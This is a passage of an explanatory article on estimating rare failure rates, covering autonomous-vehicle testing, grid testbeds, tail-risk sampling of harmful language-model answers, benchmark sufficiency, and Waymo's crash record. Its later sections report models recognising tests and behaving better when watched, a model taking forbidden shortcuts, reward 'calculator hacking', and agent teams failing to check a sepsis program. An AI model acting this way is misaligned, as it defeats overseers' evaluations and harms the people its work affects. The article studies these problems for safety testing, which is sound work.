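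### Self-driving tests since 2023

The best-known use of these ideas is a study of self-driving cars by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The virtual cars in its simulator drove like people nearly all the time. At selected moments, a neural network made one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a probability the network had learned. Because the researchers knew this probability, they could weight every crash by how likely the same manoeuvres were in natural traffic.

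The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of the task, which was to cause as many crashes as possible, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. The researchers removed those moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps, from the training data, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

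In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. In natural traffic, it crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs. Estimating this rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with plain simulation and about 91,000 with the new method, or 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 kilometres, the new method needed about 940 times fewer runs. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks, where its software reacted to virtual traffic as if it were real. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times fewer than they calculated natural traffic would require.

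The study also shows that counting failures in adversarial runs can greatly overstate the failure rate. In the basic experiment, the car crashed in 0.32% of the adversarial runs, about 20,000 times its natural rate, and the two agreed only after weighting.

One version of the method went wrong in the way Arief and colleagues had warned about. When the researchers trained the network on traffic it was controlling, the network caused more and more crashes in training, but their estimate of the natural crash rate came out too low. They found the error by comparing the estimate with the results of 234 million ordinary simulations. For a much safer system, that check would take too many simulations to be practical. The researchers' simulations also varied only the roads and the other vehicles, not conditions such as weather.

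The same group at the University of Michigan has since built the method into a safety assessment for outside testers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two tests. One resembles a driving test, with fixed scenarios at several levels of difficulty. The other sends the car on complete trips through simulated traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate.

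*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that passed six of the 14 fixed tests. Over about 3,500 simulated laps of a town course, its estimated crash rate was 3 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. Plain simulation could have measured a rate this high to within 10% in about 33,000 miles, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on a car that rarely crashes.

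The laps were more impressive as a way to find faults. At a small roundabout, the car sometimes changed its path to avoid a merging vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed test of merging could easily have missed it. The testers knew nothing about the software's internal design, but their report let the developers fix the fault.

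### When to stop, and what the results mean

Most companies that test self-driving cars rely heavily on scenarios chosen for their difficulty, because driving enough ordinary miles would cost too much. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach lacks a statistical basis. Testers have no good rule for when to stop. Covering every listed combination of test conditions is a poor stopping point, because the list depends on the levels chosen for each condition and completing it does not show how often the car will crash.

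To connect the two, Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. Testers can divide driving into classes, estimate the failure probability in each, and weight each result by how common the class is. For an invented car, the calculation might look like this:

| Class of scenario | Share of real driving scenarios | Failure probability in the class | Failures per million scenarios |
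|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out | 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Another car cuts in | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| Everything else | 94% | 1 in 100,000 | about 9 |

The car fails in about 159 of every million scenarios. A tester who ran each class equally often and counted the failures would get about 3,670 per million, which is 23 times too high.

This also gives testers a rule for when to stop. They first decide what failure probability they can accept, and stop when the upper bound on the total failure probability falls below it. Easy scenarios may then need the most tests. To show with 95% confidence that "everything else" fails less than once in 100,000 scenarios, testers need about 300,000 runs without a failure, unless they can find and target the dangerous part of that class. In 2021, Weng and colleagues had already worked out how many sampled scenarios are enough to support a related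 claim, that a car which starts within a stated range of distances and speeds will stay within a safe range.

Zhao and colleagues also show that testing difficult scenarios is not always the better way to find faults. Suppose testers divide 10,000 runs equally among 100 classes, giving each class 100 runs. This is more likely than random sampling to expose a fault that affects only a class making up 0.1% of real driving, because random sampling would give that class about ten runs. But if the class makes up 20% of driving, random sampling would give it about 2,000 runs and do better.

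Some difficult scenarios are impossible to pass. Li and colleagues criticise tests in which another vehicle breaks the traffic rules or cuts in so late that no car could brake in time, because the tester then rejects a car for a crash it could not have avoided. The Michigan group partly avoids this problem in its fixed tests by calculating how hard the car would have to brake and leaving out cases that require harder braking than any human driver managed in the data. But on its simulated trips, other drivers break the rules, and the group counts the resulting crashes.

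Both choices make sense, because a fair pass mark should exclude scenarios that no system could pass, while a crash rate should include every crash, weighted by how often people drive that way. Li and colleagues are more pessimistic than Zhao and colleagues, concluding that current methods cannot give strong enough guarantees for autopilots and that developers should design autopilots to behave consistently in the first place. Until they do, an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre may still fail a test that starts halfway through it, so testers cannot safely infer one result from the other.

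### Scenarios written by AI agents

Someone still has to propose the difficult scenarios. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used language models running on a laptop to do this. One model writes a scenario from a description of the system and its surroundings. A second model criticises the scenario, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the scenario and returns scores, which the models use to write variations on a promising scenario or to try something new.

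The researchers tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a room without hitting obstacles. It had learned the task by reinforcement learning on 15 million random layouts. They compared 512 scenarios from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators, and ran each scenario 50 times because the robot's choices vary. The robot failed more often in the language models' scenarios and had a larger number of extremely bad results, although its typical score was higher than in the random ones.

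The models also described each scenario in words, which helped the researchers see what the worst ones had in common. Two of the three worst had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. An engineer can act on such a pattern more easily than on a list of coordinates.

The method does not provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the language models were to write each scenario, so testers cannot calculate its weight. Testers could instead use the pattern to define a region, such as all rooms with at least four obstacles near the start, and sample it at random. Language models may also propose conditions missing from the testers' list, but the simulator must be able to represent them, and here the models could only rearrange tiles and obstacles.

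### The gap between simulator and reality

Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real-world estimate into three parts: chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the real-world sample, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations does not remove the bias.

They propose testing whether the failure rates estimated from real roads and from simulation agree closely enough. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on real roads (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulations (2.25%). The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. These results give only 83% confidence, and doubling the number of simulations raises it to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and meets the 95% requirement.

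A tolerance of two percentage points is wide for a rate of about 3%, and the check is almost useless for rare failures. A system that fails once in a million scenarios will almost certainly have no failures in 500 real ones. A simulator that leaves out the cause of the failure will also show none, so it will pass the check. Even with near misses, the rates can match when the causes differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore want assessors to add evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it.

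In the Michigan simulations, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. But the testers gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it recognise them from camera images, so Autoware's crash rate excludes crashes caused by a failure to detect them. Matching the human crash rate also does not show that people would behave the same way around a driverless car.

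Making simulated traffic artificially dangerous can introduce further errors. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists three kinds of bias in existing simulations of such traffic: in how road users behave, how they move, and how often different situations arise. It describes CrashSim, a simulator that uses real crashes from similar situations to guide the simulated road users. An unrealistic simulated crash can waste engineers' time, but it is much less dangerous than a real hazard that the simulator cannot produce.

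### Physical test grids

A physical test facility can expose some of these hazards because the behaviour of real equipment does not depend on a programmer's assumptions. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has a full-scale test grid that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes a voluntary programme to test AI-based grid controls on this grid. At the programme's first workshop, many suppliers acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the AI tools they wanted to sell.

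Another US facility, Stormbreaker, tests language models and AI agents in power systems. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the available tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. Like other adaptive searches, this method finds a limit but does not measure how often real conditions would exceed it.

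Physical tests are too slow to measure rare failures. If a controller ran a test grid for a whole year without failing, the rule of three would imply only that it fails fewer than about three times a year. Car tests have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues ran ten tests on a Tesla, using robotic dummies in place of a car and a child, and it passed them all. Even if those tests had been a random sample, ten passes would rule out only failure probabilities above about 26%. A single test site also cannot reproduce a power swing across a continent, like the one that preceded the Iberian blackout.

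Testers can get more from a physical grid by using it to check the simulator. They could run a few hundred scenarios on both, mostly ones where the simulated controller narrowly succeeded or failed. They could also connect real protection equipment to a simulated grid, much as Feng and colleagues put a real car among virtual ones. This might reveal faulty protection settings like those in Spain. If the real equipment disconnects at a voltage where the simulated equipment stays connected, testers must correct the simulator and repeat every run in which the voltage came near that level.

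## Rare failures in language models and agents

A language model accepts whatever a person types, so its testers cannot list the conditions it will meet and vary them in a simulator, as testers of a grid controller can. A 20-word message made from 10,000 common words could take 10⁸⁰ forms. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but nobody can list the rest or say how often people will send each one.

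A language model's answers are also random. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore refuse a question a thousand times and then give a dangerous answer to the same question.

People also use popular models so much that rare failures happen routinely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that language models receive billions of queries a day. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query will happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries. The grid controller, which makes a decision every five minutes, would take about 9,500 years to make a billion. Most chatbot failures do far less damage than a blackout, so developers can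 tolerate some kinds at a much higher rate. But a single answer that helps someone make a weapon could be catastrophic.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Safety tests usually judge one or a few answers to each query. To see what this misses, Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small models trained to refuse such requests. One query, for example, asked for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Each model first gave a single answer to each query, picking the most likely token at every step. The researchers then drew 10,000 random answers to each query, and another model judged which answers were harmful.

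| Model | Queries with a harmful answer on one try | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many tries per query, even rare mistakes by the judge can distort the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the queries, even if the model never failed. The same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms cannot explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's answers more often than Olmo's.

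Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, as Feng and colleagues did for cars. They recorded the network's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and calculated the average difference between the two. Adding this difference to the activity while the model writes, a technique called activation steering, makes harmful answers more likely. They drew answers from the steered model and weighted each harmful one by the ratio of the original model's probability of writing it to the steered model's.

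These weights are more reliable than those for cars or grids because a language model calculates the probability of every token it writes, whereas grid testers have to estimate how often each scenario occurs. However, the weights of long answers can vary enormously, as they do for long simulations. The researchers reduced this variation by having the steered model write only the beginning of an answer and the original model write the rest, so that the later tokens did not affect the weight. They also blended the two models' probabilities, so that every answer the original could give remained possible.

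The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to produce matching estimates. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 plain answers would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful example. But the researchers could check their estimates only against 10,000 plain answers per query. They estimated one probability at five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the steered model rarely does, the estimate may be far too low, as it was for the grid controller's spring failures. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack.

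### Small changes of wording

Testers can estimate the risk for one query quite precisely and still learn little about the risk for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to trick the models. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance when asked for the "leading method" to encourage "xenophobic stances".

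That is the worst of 25 rewordings, so it isn't typical. It still undermines the idea of testing one example from each group of similar inputs. If testers built a covering array from topic, language and tone, these two questions would have the same level on every condition, even though their risks differ by a factor of about two million.

Testers can learn more by measuring the risk of many queries and describing how it varies between them. Suppose 1% of queries have more than a 10% chance of a harmful answer. A random batch of 100 new queries then has a 63% chance of including at least one of these. Angell and colleagues tested predictions of this kind by using 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy, though, because a random split usually puts rewordings of the same question on both sides.

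### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how models would behave over many more queries than testers could run. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A refused query that had a one in 10,000 chance of producing that behaviour is more worrying than a refused query with a chance of one in a trillion, but a tester who records only the refusals can't distinguish them.

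The method follows how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. For many kinds of data, the mathematics of extreme values suggests that the top of the range follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. The researchers fit them to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent's size has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. A tester who saw the model refuse all 1,000 test queries would then expect the most dangerous of 100,000 queries to elicit the behavior about once in 60 tries.

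Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared these with the results for samples up to about 1,000 times larger. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. For the most dangerous query, across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close and about a third were too low.

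To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Other sentences could convey the same information, so the researchers also sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated it. In that smaller experiment, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective query would succeed in more than half of its tries.

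Many small risks can also add up, even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, about ten will produce one. Jones and colleagues forecast this total as well, and their forecasts were typically off by more than a factor of ten.

All the forecasts assume that future queries will come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who change their approach after seeing the model's answers. Such attackers look for the rare wordings that make a harmful answer likely, so a sample of ordinary requests will understate the risk they pose. The researchers expect the method to work at larger scales, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude instead of three, and nobody has checked that the pattern continues over that range.

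### What a clean benchmark can prove

Most published safety results say only how many harmful answers a model gave to a fixed set of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence a count of zero provides. The calculation compares an unsafe model, which answers harmfully at rate p_u, with an acceptable one, which does so at a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the unsafe model gives n clean answers divided by the chance that the acceptable one does:

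likelihood ratio = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 strongly favours the acceptable model.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model to 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.77, meaning the unsafe model is 77% as likely as the acceptable one to give no harmful responses. For a model initially thought equally likely to be either one, a clean result lowers the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 44%. If the harm rates are ten times higher, 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and a clean result lowers that chance to 7%.

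When the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one, testers need about 1.4/p_u clean answers to halve the odds that the model is unsafe. If they can afford 100,000 prompts, they can do this only for harm rates above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. For rarer harms, even a perfect score on all 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds. Stronger conclusions need more prompts:

| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
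|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave an unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The middle row is the rule of three again. The last row would suit a regulator who starts out undecided and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

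Kaur compared eight public test suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, against these requirements. Seven were large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing. None was large enough to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%, at which a model would pass the largest suite 12% of the time and AdvBench 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones, for which developers need other kinds of evidence.

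This audit covers only the size of the suites and uses assumed harm rates. One of the suites measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The suites that do measure harmful answers probably give less assurance than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on a few templates. If each template produced 25 prompts and the results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction would divide the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 150 independent prompts.

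Benchmark prompts also differ from what people ordinarily ask. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is expected, because the prompts were designed to imitate attackers. It is harder to check whether they resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

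Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when harm is common. This is less striking than it sounds, because both results count in the model's favour. A model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so a model that gives only one is probably the safer kind, and a model that gives none is even more likely to be.

### Getting more evidence from each test

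Kaur's limit applies to independent prompts that each give a yes-or-no result, so testers can do better with more informative tests. Suppose a team of expert attackers can get harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If their campaign against a new model fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence. However, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attackers send hundreds of prompts, because they choose each prompt based on earlier answers.

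A failed campaign can be weak evidence that a model is safe, even if the attackers usually succeed against dangerous models. If they succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. These percentages are invented. To measure the first, testers would have to run the campaign on models they know to be dangerous, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes such a measurement.

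Testers can also use a more sensitive judge that counts borderline answers as failures. This raises the rate of countable events, perhaps enough for a feasible test to measure. Jones and colleagues' elicitation probabilities go further by giving a number for every refusal. But testers who rely on near misses must assume that these have the same causes as the serious failures.

### Models that recognise a test

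Even a large, well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The resulting difference between test results and behaviour in use is known as the evaluation gap.

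Bengio and colleagues also describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged". The systems solve some very difficult problems yet struggle with apparently simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model that passes a hard test will pass an easier one. Li and colleagues found the same difficulty with autopilots.

Estimating a failure rate from tests assumes that test conditions match real use, but they don't match if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, which would normally support a failure rate below 0.1%. If it suspected a test in 90% of them and always behaved well when it did, only the other 300 provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1%. If it suspected every test, the results would set no upper limit, and running more of these tests would not help.

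An informal experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

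Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

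Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the task was a test made no significant difference. Naming the test's real purpose improved the results substantially, while naming a false purpose made them substantially worse. This may explain why one line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the line mentioned agent behaviour as well as a benchmark. Testers therefore need to know both whether the model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for.

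Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can search that text for such guesses. But this method may become less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes the institute's pre-release tests, warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Replaying real conversations

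Developers can remove many of the clues that a model is being tested by building the test from real conversations. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new model showed about as much suspicion that it was being tested as it did in ordinary use.

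The replayed conversations also provide an operational profile, which the designers of a first grid controller would have to guess. But it comes from the previous model's users, who may ask a more capable model for different things. Such changes in use caused less error than differences between the simulated and real software, especially where the model used tools such as web search.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of comparable cases. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were correct in 54%. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When little changed between models, assuming the old rates still applied worked about as well as the method.

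The researchers' largest error for GPT-5.4, the last of the four models, was in predicting "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in an earlier model. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to the imperfect simulation, and calculate that with a perfect one, every prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real figure.

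The method also detects only fairly common behaviour. The researchers aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or about one in 33,000. Misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies, so they still consider deliberately difficult tests crucial for finding rare, severe failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests, monitoring and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short.

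### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly have several AI agents work together, and tests of one agent may not predict how the team will behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, on the same programming tasks. All nine ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not do both, so they had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average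 would be $1,445.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's program did, a drop of 59 percentage points in the share caught. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, where the popularity of recommended news articles conflicted with their accuracy, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five, at 3 points. Testers could not have predicted the team's behaviour from the single agent's results, or from the team's results on the other task.

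Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. Averaged across the models, the single agent did 24 points better than the team. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

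Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

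Similar gaps could appear if a grid's owner divided the controller's work among agents for forecasting, switching and battery storage. Each agent might pass its own tests even though no test checked whether their combined decisions overloaded a transformer. The owner would have to test the whole team, and retest it after changing its roles, tools or communication channels. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times, which was enough to reveal a drop of 59 points. But 30 runs without a dangerous failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%.

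## What experience in operation adds

Once people use an AI system every day, it soon meets far more situations than testers could arrange. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, are the best example so far. Their record is good enough to settle some questions that testing could not. But the fleet with the best record blocked streets across San Francisco one evening in December 2025.

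### From RAND's calculation to Waymo's record

Ten years ago, collecting evidence on this scale looked impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers needed other ways to demonstrate safety. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that their paper mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the same kind of argument more than 20 years earlier.

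The calculation was sound, but a commercial fleet gathers miles much faster than a hundred test cars. Google's sister company Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, according to its *From the road* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million of these miles in five US areas, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which the last two columns follow:

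| Miles up to | Total miles | Reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | about 38 | about 3 |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 94% | about 50 | about 3 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | about 58 | about 3 |

The count stayed at about three over the fleet's next 100 million miles, a distance in which human drivers would have had about 20 such crashes. Some recent cases may be missing, because Waymo adds a crash to this count only after it obtains the police report. But three is so far below 58 that luck alone cannot explain the difference. Even allowing for luck, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

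The comparison covers only some kinds of driving. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city its cars use most, but not the time of day.

An independent study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, examined 736 crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. The researchers kept only the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Crashes with injuries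 were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### Counting deaths

The evidence about deaths is weaker. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would only just have met the test. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

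Even deciding which crashes to count is difficult. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, describes a crash in August 2026 in which an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had detected him earlier and slowed to about 5 miles an hour. He struck its side and later died. Police said nobody was at fault, but Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one counts as a fatal crash. RAND's test takes 275 million miles if there are no deaths, about 435 million if there is one, and about 578 million if there are two.

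RAND's benchmark is also a poor match for a robotaxi fleet. It covers all US roads, including the freeways that Waymo leaves out. It also counts deaths differently. If two human drivers collide and one dies, the national rate includes one death and the miles of both cars. A fleet that owns only one of the cars would divide the same death by fewer miles, because it counts only its own car's. A fair benchmark would therefore count cars involved in fatal crashes per mile on similar streets, and it could differ considerably from RAND's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

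Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but like all simulated tests, it depends on the simulator's accuracy.

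### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

That Saturday, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote human assistant and waits for the reply before proceeding.

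In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals were dark; the cars were crossing them without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began to recall cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and answers slowed |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended the service |

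Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although several news reports described more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, people had to fetch the car.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says stalled Waymos held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

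Yet Waymo could handle each part of the problem separately, and the trouble came from the number of cars requesting confirmation at once. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Remote assistants usually answered promptly. The confirmation checks dated from the early days of the service and had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

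KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country. Such an arrangement can fail abruptly when requests for help increase. To use invented numbers, suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, cars usually wait only seconds. If requests rise by two thirds, to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes.

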